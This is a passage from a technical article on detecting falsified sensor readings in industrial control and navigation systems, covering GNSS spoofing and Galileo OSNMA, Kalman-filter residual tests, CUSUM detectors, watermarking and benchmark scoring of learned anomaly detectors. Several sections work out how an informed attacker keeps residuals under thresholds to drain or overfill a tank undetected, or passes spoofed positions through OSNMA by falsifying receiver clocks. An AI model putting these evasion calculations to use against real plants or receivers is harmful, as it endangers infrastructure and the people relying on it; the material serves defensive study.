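"Almost all" offers less reassurance for power grids and pipe networks, because each quantity in them affects only a few nearby meters. Liu and colleagues needed only 4 meters for an undetectable attack on a 1,122-meter grid. By the 2q condition, two false meters in the right places on that grid would be enough to make it impossible to correct the readings with certainty from a single set. The total number of sensors can therefore be a poor guide to security.

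Even when correction is possible, it can take a lot of computing. The ideal method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data, but this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Fawzi and colleagues instead adapted a faster method from error-correcting codes. For a single set of readings, it minimises the sum of the residuals' absolute values rather than the sum of their squares.

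In the five-meter example, suppose the meters on the first pipe read 11 and 10, those on the second both read 6, and the outlet meter reads 16. Least squares estimates the flows as 10.375 and 5.875 because the false reading of 11 distorts both estimates. Minimising the sum of absolute errors gives exactly 10 and 6, which leaves the whole error on the false meter. This method is faster than the ideal search but can fail in some systems where that search would succeed, so designers have to check how many false sensors it can handle in their system.

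### When every satellite signal is false

The ship spoofing described earlier is a physical version of a = Hc. An attacker who counterfeits all the satellite signals can give each one the arrival time it would have at a chosen false position. The signals then agree with one another, so RAIM detects no fault. Extra satellites help only if the attacker leaves some of their signals uncounterfeited and the receiver still tracks those signals. Using several constellations, such as GPS and Galileo, forces the attacker to counterfeit more signals, but RAIM still can't detect the attack if all the counterfeits are consistent with the same false position.

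Authentication adds information that the attacker can't simply calculate. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, offers this to civilian users through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). OSNMA authenticates the navigation message, which gives the satellite's orbit and clock corrections, but not the ranging code, which lets the receiver measure when the signal arrived.

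Satellites can't share one permanent secret key with millions of receivers, because anyone who extracted the key from a receiver could forge messages. OSNMA solves this by releasing each key only after its tag, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*. A satellite sends navigation data in one 30-second block, a short authentication tag in the next, and the key that produced the tag in the one after that. The receiver stores the data and tag until the key arrives, then recalculates the tag and checks that the two match. By the time a forger learns the key, receivers no longer accept new tags made with it.

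Each key is a hash, a one-way scrambling, of the key that the satellites will release next. A receiver can verify a new key by hashing it repeatedly until the result matches an earlier key that Galileo signed. Nobody can reverse the hash to predict a future key.

The scheme works only if the receiver's clock is roughly right. If the clock is several minutes slow, the receiver still treats a key as secret after its release, so a forger can use it. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) therefore limit clock uncertainty to 15 seconds for the usual settings. A slower set of tags, whose keys come five minutes later, allows another 150 seconds. The time must also come from a trustworthy source, because Wang and colleagues got false positions past OSNMA on two commercial receivers after also falsifying the receivers' clocks.

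### What OSNMA covers today

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every truck and bus newly registered in the EU has needed a smart tachograph with OSNMA to record driving times, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Many existing receivers need only new software to use OSNMA, as ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* explains. *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) lists planned extensions, including authentication of GPS navigation messages and an update to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

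The European Union's guidelines state that a position from OSNMA data "cannot be considered authenticated", because the receiver has not verified the ranging measurements. The EU's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement it. It also offers no certification for receivers. A car or aircraft can use OSNMA as one of several checks, but not as the only one.

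Jamming can also interrupt authentication. Islam, Hammarberg and colleagues at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded real interference in eastern Estonia, in a study whose abstract appears in RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026). The receiver kept tracking satellites, but authentication failed for some of them, even though nobody was spoofing. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of spoofing during heavy interference. If a receiver rejects all unauthenticated data, a jammer can deprive it of a position.

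### Copied messages and delayed rebroadcasts

OSNMA authenticates the navigation message but not the ranging code, so an attacker can attach a genuine, current message to a counterfeit code with a false arrival time. The message passes authentication, but the receiver computes the wrong position.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service is meant to close this gap by encrypting a ranging code. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator for testing receivers, explains the process. The receiver downloads short pieces of the code before they are broadcast, encrypted with OSNMA keys that the satellites have not yet released. When the satellites broadcast those pieces, the receiver records the raw signal. Once the key arrives, the receiver decrypts its copy and checks that the code appears in the recording at the expected time. Receivers don't need to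 store a secret key, and an attacker can't generate the encrypted code ahead of time.

ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports the first position fix with these signals, on 16 September 2026, when five satellites transmitted them for two hours. Receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from the encrypted signals, and the Norwegian site was hosting deliberate jamming and spoofing tests. This shows that the method works, but two hours is too short to estimate how often it would fail. Validation is due in 2027, before the service becomes operational. Receivers can also check the signals only after they arrive, and satellites release a new key only every 30 seconds, so the result may come too late for a landing approach that requires a warning within 6.2 seconds.

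Neither service can detect meaconing, the rebroadcast of a complete genuine signal. berthub.eu's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* describes its simplest form, in which an attacker records the signals in one place and retransmits them in another. The retransmitted message and ranging code are both authentic. *Assessment of a Low Power Offset BPSK Component for Spreading Code Authentication* concludes that authenticating either of them is not enough by itself to expose this attack, although it can make a receiver's other checks more effective.

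RAIM also misses retransmission, because it delays all the signals by the same amount. In the least-squares equations, a common delay looks exactly like an error in the receiver's clock, which is one of the four unknowns. The receiver therefore calculates the position of the antenna that recorded the signals and a clock error that is slightly too large, and the residuals stay small. OSNMA's clock check tolerates errors of many seconds, so it can't detect a delay of ten microseconds, but a receiver with a very stable clock might detect the sudden jump.

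The European Union's guidelines recommend several further checks inside the receiver, which can look for unusual signal power, sudden changes in its measurements, or a faint genuine signal beside the one it is tracking. A receiver with several antennas can also measure the direction each signal comes from. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, whereas signals from a single rebroadcasting antenna all come from one direction, so an attacker would need transmitters in several places to defeat this check. Outside the receiver, a vehicle can compare its satellite position with its wheel and motion sensors, which don't depend on radio signals.

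## How does a model of the physics expose false readings over time?

The least-squares test in the previous section compares sensors with one another at a single moment. Physical quantities change in predictable ways, so a controller can also check a reading, even from a lone gauge, against a prediction from earlier readings, as in the first section's tank example. A slow ramp can still go undetected in the noise, so it is useful to ask how far the reading can move from the true value before a test raises an alarm.

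### Predict, compare and correct

The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which repeats three steps for every new reading. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, apply it to data from water plants in essentially this form:

predict: x̂ₖ⁻ = Ax̂ₖ₋₁ + Buₖ₋₁
compare: rₖ = yₖ − Cx̂ₖ⁻
correct: x̂ₖ = x̂ₖ⁻ + Lrₖ

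x̂ₖ is the state estimate at step k, and the minus sign marks the prediction made before the reading arrives. A describes how the process evolves by itself, B describes the effect of the commands u, and C describes the readings that perfect sensors would give. yₖ is the actual readings, and rₖ is the residual. The gain L sets how much of the residual the filter adds to its estimate.

For the tank, A and C are both 1. Suppose the estimate is 600 mm, the flows should add 1 mm, and the gain is 0.2. The filter predicts 601 mm. If the gauge reads 603 mm, the residual is 2 mm, and the filter raises its estimate by a fifth of that, to 601.4 mm.

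The best gain depends on how noisy the gauge is compared with the process. If the gauge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.89 mm and the flows vary enough to shift the level by 0.2 mm a second, the best gain is 0.2 and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 mm. Predicting from the last reading alone, as in the first section's example, would raise that standard deviation to 1.28 mm, because each residual would include the random errors of two readings.

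The correction step gradually hides a small fixed error, because it moves the estimate towards the false reading. If the gauge suddenly starts to read 1 mm too high, the average residual is 1 mm at first, then 0.8 mm, then 0.64 mm. The error soon disappears from the residuals, although it can't mislead the controller by more than 1 mm. To keep the average residual at 1 mm, the gauge's error has to grow by 0.2 mm every second.

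### One reading at a time, or many together

With several sensors, a detector has to combine their residuals into one number. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, compare three ways to do so. The chi-squared test calculates

zₖ = rₖᵀΣ⁻¹rₖ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of healthy residuals, and raises an alarm when zₖ exceeds a threshold. In a healthy system with p sensors, zₖ follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. With three sensors it averages 3 and exceeds 11.3 on 1% of readings. With a single gauge, it is just the squared residual divided by its variance.

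The windowed version adds up the last ℓ values of zₖ, and the sum has pℓ degrees of freedom. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. For one gauge and errors in one direction, it is

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − b)

with an alarm when Sₖ exceeds a threshold τ. The constant b pulls the total back towards zero as long as the residuals are healthy. A persistent error larger than b makes it climb. Tunga and colleagues feed zₖ into the sum instead of rₖ, which covers all the sensors at once but discards the direction of the error.

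In the tank example, the running total helps because a test on single residuals is slow to detect a small shift. Suppose the sensor gives one reading a second, the residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the test checks only for readings that are too high. A threshold of 4.23 mm on single residuals gives about one false alarm a day. If the average residual shifts from zero to 1 mm, a residual must still exceed that average by 3.23 mm to trigger the alarm, which takes about 1,600 readings, or 27 minutes.

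A CUSUM with b = 0.5 mm and τ = 9.5 mm also gives about one false alarm a day. After the same shift, its total climbs by an average of 0.5 mm a reading and passes 9.5 mm after about 19 readings. In the first section's attack, the gauge error grew by 0.5 mm a second, so the average residual would settle at 2.5 mm. A mirror-image CUSUM for low readings would detect the attack in roughly ten seconds.

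These figures depend on an accurate model. If the inlet delivers 5% more water than the model assumes, the average residual is 0.25 mm whenever the valve is fully open, even though the gauge is healthy. The single-reading test then raises a false alarm about every 8 hours of filling. The CUSUM raises one about every 27 minutes because it is more sensitive to small persistent errors, including the model's own. *OT-DETECT* (2026) notes that CUSUM-type tests are effective when their designers have specified the residual distributions accurately, and proposes a test that doesn't assume this.

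### What an attacker can hide from each test

Suppose an attacker knows the filter, the test and its threshold, and replaces the gauge's signal. Each second, the attacker reports a level just under 4.23 mm above the prediction. The filter raises its estimate by 0.2 × 4.23 = 0.85 mm. To keep the estimate at the set point, the controller lets out 0.85 mm of water. The residual is the same size the next second, and the gap between the estimate and the true level keeps growing.

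The true level would fall by about 3 m in an hour, which is more than the tank holds. From a starting level of 0.8 m, the tank would be empty after 16 minutes without triggering an alarm.

The CUSUM leaves much less room. Its total is always at least as large as the sum of the residuals minus b for each reading, so over n readings an attacker who triggers no alarm must satisfy

sum of residuals ≤ bn + τ

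The threshold τ allows a one-off change of about 2 mm in the level. The long-run average can't exceed b, which is 0.5 mm, so the level moves by at most 0.1 mm a second, or about 0.36 m in an hour.

| | Threshold on single readings | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 4.23 mm | b = 0.5 mm, τ = 9.5 mm |
| False alarms | About one a day | About one a day |
| Readings needed to detect a 1 mm shift | About 1,600 | About 19 |
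| Largest lasting average residual without an alarm | Just under 4.23 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Hidden movement of the level in an hour | About 3 m | About 0.36 m |
| Shortest hidden route from the high mark to a spill | About 6 minutes | About 50 minutes |

The last row assumes the mirror-image tests, since the attacker has to report low readings to make the tank overflow. In that case, operators will discover the attack before the tank overflows if they independently check the level more often than every 50 minutes, for example with a sight glass.

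A smaller b would restrict the attacker further. Setting b to 0.25 mm and raising τ to 17.4 mm halves the hidden movement to 0.18 m an hour, and the CUSUM still gives about one false alarm a day. But the 5% flow error would then cause a false alarm about every six minutes of filling. The accuracy of the physical model therefore limits how tightly the test can constrain an attacker.

Designers can also change the gain. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.05 gives the false readings less influence and, with the single-reading test, cuts the hidden movement from 3 m an hour to about 0.84 m an hour. In normal operation, the estimate's standard error rises from 0.4 mm to 0.63 mm. The larger drawback is that the filter responds more slowly to a real change that the model did not predict, such as a leak.

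### Judging detectors by the damage they permit

The table compares how much damage an undetected attacker can do under each of the two tests at a given rate of false alarms, a measure that Urbina and colleagues proposed. They surveyed earlier research and found that the vast majority of proposals tested single readings.

Tests on the plant's acidity control show why detecting a few sample attacks proves little. A simple linear model with a CUSUM test caught every attack tried at first, including one in which a pump kept running while reporting that it was off, which the single-reading test missed. But when attacks were designed to evade the detector, an attacker facing a linear model could push the water below pH 5, where it damages membranes and pipes, in less than three minutes. Against the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. No model prevented it indefinitely, and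 the settings compared produced a false alarm at least once every two minutes.

The water tank experiments included 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes. The single-reading test prevented a spill only with very small thresholds, which caused many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented a spill while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is based on about three false alarms in an eight-hour run without attacks, so a longer run might give a rather different figure.

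No single test environment is suitable for measuring both false alarms and the damage attacks cause. Urbina and colleagues recommend counting false alarms with data from working plants, since a laboratory rig is smaller and more orderly. They measured damage on a testbed and in simulations, because no operator would allow them to attack a working plant. In their simulations, they also found that a controller that corrects for accumulated past errors limited the harm from falsified pump commands, with no change to the detector.

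### The states a hidden attacker can reach

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, generalise this kind of calculation. Let e be the estimation error, the true state minus the estimate. From one step to the next it follows

eₖ₊₁ = Feₖ − Lrₖ + vₖ

where F describes the process, like A above, and v is the natural disturbance. Falsified readings affect this error only through the residual r, so any limit on the residual also limits the attacker.

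How useful that limit is depends on the process. In a closed tank, F is 1, so errors persist and a constant residual makes them grow in a straight line. If the tank drained through an open outlet, a higher level would cause a faster outflow, so deviations would gradually shrink. If they shrank by 1% each second, the attack hidden from the single-reading test would push the estimate's error to at most about 85 mm, and the one hidden from the CUSUM would push it to at most about 10 mm.

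An unstable process, such as a rocket balancing on its thrust, amplifies deviations instead. Murguia and Ruths note that the reachable error is then unbounded, however small the permitted residuals are. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) warns that an attacker may destabilise the estimator while the residual stays within its permitted region, and restricts its analysis to systems where the error stays bounded.

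The limits also depend on which of the two definitions of stealth from the second section applies. Murguia and Ruths call an attack that never crosses the threshold a zero-alarm attack, and one that keeps the alarm rate unchanged a hidden attack. With one false alarm a day on the tank, an hour without alarms would not look unusual.

An attacker can stay hidden by triggering alarms no more often than the expected false alarm rate. Tunga and colleagues point out that such attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the system has further checks. The test counts alarms but ignores their size, so a residual of 1 m raises the same single alarm as one of 5 mm. With a gain of 0.2, the 1 m residual would move the estimate by 20 cm. A simple defence is to cap the correction that any one reading can make, or to treat very large residuals separately.

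Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no bounded region is certain to contain the error. Murguia and Ruths therefore calculate an ellipsoid, a multidimensional oval, that bounds the errors a hidden attacker can produce while the noise and residuals stay within limits that hold with a chosen probability. They also show how to choose the estimator's gain to shrink this region.

Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Grounds for Suspicion*, use such regions to warn operators of possible danger rather than to detect attacks. In their simulated chemical reactor, an attacker slowly biases the level sensor, and the vessel overflows 34 hours later without an alarm from the chi-squared test. Because the attacker controls the readings, the system calculates whether an undetected attack could already have moved the true level into the dangerous range. Operators can use its warnings to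 see when an independent measurement would be most valuable, but a warning is not evidence of an attack.

The calculation has to be fast enough to run during operation. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) does the heavy computation, finding the region's shape, in advance. The monitor then only places the region around each predicted state and measures its distance from the unsafe zone, which takes less time than the interval between two readings.

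### Attacks that no monitor can see

A better test can reduce what noise conceals, but some attacks would remain invisible without any noise at all. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2013) defined the limit in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*. For a linear process without noise, an attack is undetectable if two starting states x₁ and x₂ exist such that

output from x₁ under attack = output from x₂ without attack

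at all times. A monitor that receives only the commands and readings then has no basis for telling the two situations apart, however good its model or its computer.

If a gauge already reads 0.3 m low when the monitor starts, the monitor cannot detect the error, because the readings rise and fall exactly like those of a healthy gauge on a tank with 0.3 m less water. The monitor can detect the same offset if it begins while the monitor is running, because the reading then jumps. A slow ramp, in which the error grows steadily, can stay hidden only if there is noise. In a noise-free tank with known flows, even a ramp of 0.01 mm a second would contradict the model.

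The coordinated errors a = Hc from the previous section are the single-moment version of this result. Over time, the attacker's false state change c must also evolve as a real one would, so that cₖ₊₁ = Acₖ. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) summarises this condition for linear systems. A constant offset meets the condition on the tank, but on a moving vehicle a constant false speed would have to come with a steadily growing false position.

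The same limit applies to the zero-dynamics and covert attacks described earlier. In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and subtracts the effect of the change from every reading, so the monitor receives the output of an undisturbed process. The defender has to add something outside the attacker's reach. This could be another sensor, such as a float switch near the brim that isn't on the gauge's network, or a signal the attacker doesn't know.

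### A secret signal in the commands

A secret signal is most useful against replay attacks. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) analyses why an ordinary detector can miss a replay and how to respond.

When a recording replaces the live readings, the filter keeps correcting its estimate towards the recording. Suppose the tank's controller removes a tenth of the estimated deviation each second and the filter's gain is 0.2. Any mismatch is then multiplied by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 each second, so a 3 mm difference at the switch falls to about 0.1 mm after ten seconds. From then on, the residuals are those of the recording, which were normal.

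To detect replayed sensor recordings, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the control commands, a method now called physical watermarking. The filter receives the same signal and includes its effect in each prediction. Live readings also reflect the signal, so their residuals, the differences between readings and predictions, don't change. A replayed recording reflects an older random signal, so its readings no longer match the predictions.

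The drawback is that the process actually moves at random. The table shows the effect for the tank, where an adjustable valve adds or removes a fixed amount of water each second according to a secret coin toss.

| Random adjustment per second | Variation of the true level (standard deviation) | Average squared residual, live readings | Average squared residual, replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 mm | 1.00 mm² | 1.00 mm² |
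| ±0.2 mm | 0.76 mm | 1.00 mm² | 1.17 mm² |
| ±0.5 mm | 1.30 mm | 1.00 mm² | 2.04 mm² |

In normal operation, the sum of 60 squared residuals averages 60 and exceeds 88 only 1% of the time. During a replay with the larger signal, the sum averages about 122, so the test usually catches the replay within about a minute. With the smaller signal, the sum averages only 70, and the detector needs at least ten minutes of data to catch most replays at the same 1% false alarm rate.

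A millimetre of extra movement in the level of a water tank is harmless, but producing it demands a lot of the valve. Adjusting the level by ±0.5 mm means changing the flow by a litre a second in either direction, which would use the whole range of an inlet that delivers up to 2 litres a second. In other systems the movement itself may be harmful, for example in a reactor that must hold its temperature closely. Azzam and colleagues caution in *Grounds for Suspicion* that the trade-off may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

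Watermarking also works only against attackers who discard the live readings. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) proves that it doesn't help against someone who adds an error to them. The live part of the reading still responds to the secret signal, and the filter predicts that response, so the two cancel and leave the same residual as without the watermark. The slow ramp is one such attack. An attacker who can read the commands and has a good model can also calculate the expected response and add it to a fabricated reading.

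Miao and colleagues propose hiding the secret in the readings instead, by having the sensors multiply them by a secret matrix before sending them. The receiver then reverses the operation. Suppose two gauges measure the same tank, and an attacker on the network adds 10 mm to both transmitted values, trying to keep them in agreement. If the secret matrix has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), decoding turns the errors into 14 mm and 2 mm, so the gauges disagree by 12 mm.

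Coding sensor readings with a matrix takes less computation than encrypting every reading. It doesn't protect against a spoofed physical signal, because the readings are already false when the sensors code them. An attacker who observes enough traffic may also be able to estimate the matrix, so the system has to keep changing it.

### Residuals that are too regular

The attacks on the threshold and the CUSUM leave evidence in the residuals. Healthy residuals fluctuate irregularly and are positive about half the time, but an attacker who wants to push the level in one direction needs residuals biased in that direction.

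*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) adds two statistical tests for this. One, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the residuals in a window by absolute size, starting at 1 for the smallest, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. With 100 healthy residuals, each sum should be near 2,525. If all the residuals are positive, the positive sum is 5,050 and the negative sum is zero.

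The other test counts runs, which are unbroken stretches of rising or falling residuals. A window of 100 healthy residuals has about 66 runs, and the count is outside 58 to 73 roughly 5% of the time. An attacker who repeats a pattern of three rises and one fall produces about 50 runs.

In simulations of a small ground vehicle with all tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the signed-rank test raised an alarm on 99.8% of readings during an attack that slightly biased the residuals, while the simple threshold and the CUSUM raised alarms on about 4%. During an attack with the repeating pattern, the runs test raised an alarm on every reading, while the other tests stayed near 5%. Bonczek and colleagues also tried both attacks on a real vehicle, which entered a forbidden area each time. The threshold missed both attacks, but the alarm rate of one randomness test rose during each.

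An attacker who knows about these tests can adapt to them. The best attack on the signed-rank test makes some residuals as large as the threshold allows and gives the rest tiny values of the opposite sign. The tiny residuals have the lowest ranks, so they must make up about 71% of the total to balance the positive and negative rank sums, which leaves about 29% at the threshold.

On the tank, such an attacker could still move the level by about 0.9 m an hour without triggering a single-reading threshold, down from 3 m. The CUSUM's limit is still tighter, at 0.36 m. Randomness tests are therefore most useful against attackers who don't expect them.

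A simpler detector by Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, stores no window of past readings. It adds 1 to a counter when the chi-squared value zₖ is above a reference point and subtracts 1 when it is below, never going below zero. If the reference is the median and the counter resets at 10, the counter reaches 10 about once every 110 readings in a healthy system. If an attacker holds zₖ just below the alarm threshold, it reaches 10 about every 10 readings. A second counter works in the opposite direction to detect suspiciously small residuals.

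Kreso and colleagues compare the whole distribution of recent residuals with the healthy one. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For one gauge with a healthy standard deviation of 1 mm, it is

D = ½(s² − 1 + m² − ln s²)

where m is the average of the recent residuals and s² their variance. A healthy window of 60 readings exceeds about 0.08 only 1% of the time. If an attacker holds the residuals near 0.5 mm with a scatter of just 0.1 mm, D is about 1.9. The logarithm makes this test react strongly to residuals that vary too little, which a test of size alone would accept.

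Kreso and colleagues tested the multi-sensor version on recorded attacks from two water testbeds. It detected 77% of the attack data on one and 51% on the other, where several attacks stayed within the normal noise. For a long manipulation of a water level, it raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for a large learned model. The attacks were recorded before Kreso and colleagues built the detector, so the results don't show what an attacker who had studied it could hide.

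### An attack learned from recordings

Most of these bounds assume an attacker who knows the model, the filter and the threshold. The October 2026 study by ud din and colleagues suggests that an attacker may not need this knowledge. The attacker in their study instead trains a neural network on recordings of normal operation.

In a simulated lane change at 20 km/h, false readings of the vehicle's sideways position pushed it up to 2.51 m out of position, and it spent 3.37 seconds outside its lane. The chi-squared test raised alarms on 0.7% of readings during the attack, slightly less than its normal 0.9%. On a test bench that combined real vehicle electronics with a simulated truck, the truck's speed rose 7.7 km/h above normal while the alarms stayed at their usual rate.

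They also tested five learned intrusion detectors in the lane-change simulation. The two that monitored only the falsified signal caught 0.1% of the attack readings. The three that compared several signals caught between 23% and 28%, because the vehicle's real movement showed up in sensors the attacker had not altered. Two of those three had been trained on labelled examples of the same attack.

With three sensors, the chi-squared statistic should average about 3. It averaged 3.01 in normal driving but fell to 2.21 during the attack. Over thousands of readings, such a drop is unlikely to be chance, but an alarm that responds only to high values misses it. A test for residuals that are too small might have caught the attack, at least until an attacker trained the network to evade that test too.

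The attack also depends on access that a defender can deny. The attacker has to read and overwrite messages on the vehicle's network, which is possible because the messages are not authenticated. The attacker also needs to read the other sensors. Without those readings, the largest departure fell from 2.51 m to 0.83 m.

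## How well do learned anomaly detectors work in industrial plants?

The tests in the previous section need a mathematical model of the process. A single equation can model a tank, but a treatment plant is harder to model because it has dozens of pumps, valves, filters and dosing units that affect one another. Many researchers have therefore trained machine learning models on recordings of normal operation and used them as anomaly detectors. The published scores are often high, but some of the highest come from a scoring rule under which random alarms also score well. Alarm thresholds can also fail badly when a plant's normal behaviour changes.

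### From a recording to an alarm

The trained model either predicts each new reading from earlier ones or compresses the current readings and reconstructs them. As in the physics-based tests, the detector combines the residuals into a score and compares it with a threshold.

This approach doesn't need examples of attacks, which plants rarely have. It relies on the model reproducing normal readings well and abnormal ones badly.

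*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu, 2025) compares ways of turning many sensors' scores into one alarm. A detector can average the scores and apply a single threshold, but with 51 sensors this divides a large error on one of them by 51. It can instead give each sensor its own threshold and raise an alarm if any score exceeds its threshold, but this creates more opportunities for false alarms. If 51 independent sensors each exceed their thresholds on 0.1% of normal readings, at least one will do so about 5% of the time.

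When engineers have no examples of attacks, they often set the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the detector's scores on normal data. A threshold at the 99th percentile should give false alarms on 1% of normal readings if the plant keeps behaving as it did when that data was recorded.

### Three ways to learn normal behaviour

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of sensors that vary most in normal operation. Suppose two gauges measure the same tank. Their readings rise and fall together, so on a graph of one against the other they lie close to a straight line. PCA keeps the direction of that line and discards the rest:

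x̂ = PPᵀx
score = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x contains the readings minus their normal averages, and the columns of P are the directions that PCA keeps. If the gauges read 10 mm and 4 mm above average, the nearest point on the line has both at 7 mm, so the score is 3² + 3² = 18. If both read 100 mm above average, the score is zero because they agree.

In this form, PCA uses readings from only one moment at a time, so it can't distinguish a rising level from a falling one. A recurrent autoencoder uses a sequence of readings. Its encoder, often a type of neural network called an LSTM, processes the sequence one time step at a time and updates a fixed-size set of numbers that serves as its memory. One minute of readings from 51 sensors contains 3,060 numbers, while the memory might hold 64. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the whole minute from those 64 numbers.

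Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared reconstruction error on normal data. The memory is too small to store every reading, so accurate reconstruction depends on regularities in the data, such as the level rising while the inlet is open and the pump is off. If the level rises with the inlet closed, the reconstruction should be poor.

*PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Graph Deviation Network (GDN) learns which sensors are related. Training gives each sensor a list of numbers, and GDN links sensors whose lists are similar. It predicts a sensor's next value from recent readings of that sensor and its linked neighbours, giving some neighbours more weight than others. If an attacker falsifies a tank's level gauge, readings from related flow meters can make the prediction differ from the false level. Sensors whose readings differ greatly from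 their predictions also give operators a place to start looking.

### The test plants

Most comparisons use recordings from a few test facilities. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) and WADI (Water Distribution) are water testbeds in Singapore, and are the two on which Kreso and colleagues tested their detector in the previous section. HAI combines real control equipment with a simulation of steam and hydroelectric power generation. The table draws on Boggia and colleagues for the water data and, for HAI, on Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*

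| | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 51 | 127 | 79 |
| Normal recording | 7 days | 14 days | About 11 days |
| Recording with attacks | 4 days | 2 days | Just under 5 days |
| Attack intervals | 35 | 14 | 50 |
| Share of test readings under attack | 12% | 6% | 2% |

The attacks on SWaT last from under two minutes to about ten hours. The longest contains about 66% of all the attack readings, so a detector could find that share of the readings while missing the other 34 attacks.

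### Precision, recall and point adjustment

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attack readings that trigger an alarm. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For example, Bommireddy and colleagues list GDN's published SWaT results as 99% precision and 68% recall, which give an F1 of 0.81.

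Many studies change the detector's output before calculating these scores. With point adjustment, a single alarm anywhere in an attack interval counts as if the detector had flagged every reading in it. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to alert an operator.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 readings, 100 of which were taken during one attack. A detector flags one of those 100 readings and nine of the other 900.

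| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 1 | 9 | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| After adjustment | 100 | 9 | 92% | 100% | 0.96 |

Nine of the ten alarms are still false, as expected from flagging readings at random. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that random scores on SWaT got an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment and 0.216 without it. Flagging every reading would also get 0.216 without the adjustment. Long attacks explain much of the difference between the two scores. Even a detector that flags one reading in a thousand at random is almost certain to hit a ten-hour attack, and point adjustment then counts the whole attack as detected, which is two thirds of the attack data.

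Researchers have proposed several replacements for point adjustment, but these have weaknesses too. One of them, affiliation F1, gives credit for alarms close to an attack. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), random scores had an affiliation F1 of 0.69 on SWaT, compared with 0.62 for PCA, even though PCA distinguished attacks from normal data far better.

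*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested replacement metrics on six other benchmarks. When run only once, random detectors rarely scored close to the best real detector on any metric. But if someone reported only the best of several random detectors, affiliation F1 became easy to inflate after three attempts, and AUC-based metrics (described below) after about ten. Metrics based on precision and recall across many thresholds hardly changed.

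### What the AUC measures

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack reading a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on the choice of threshold. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two attack readings score 5 and 2, and two normal readings score 3 and 1. The attack reading scores higher in three of the four pairs of one attack and one normal reading, so the AUC is 0.75.

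A detector with a good AUC can still raise useless alarms. If every score doubles after the threshold has been set, the AUC stays the same, but normal readings may now exceed the threshold. The AUC can also look acceptable when most alarms would be false, because it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. Average precision, which summarises precision across levels of recall, shows this problem. For one detector on WADI, Shi and colleagues found an AUC of 0.675 but an average precision of only 0.099, compared with the 0.067 expected from random scores.

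### When normal operation no longer looks normal

In August 2026, Shi and colleagues published a study of why detectors fail. They used stored residuals from five detectors, each run on SWaT, WADI and HAI. GDN and FuSAGNet use sensor graphs, TranAD uses transformers, and NSIBF combines a neural network with a filter related to the Kalman filter. GeCo derives explicit process models from normal operation.

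They scored all the residuals in the same way:

e = ½(r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)

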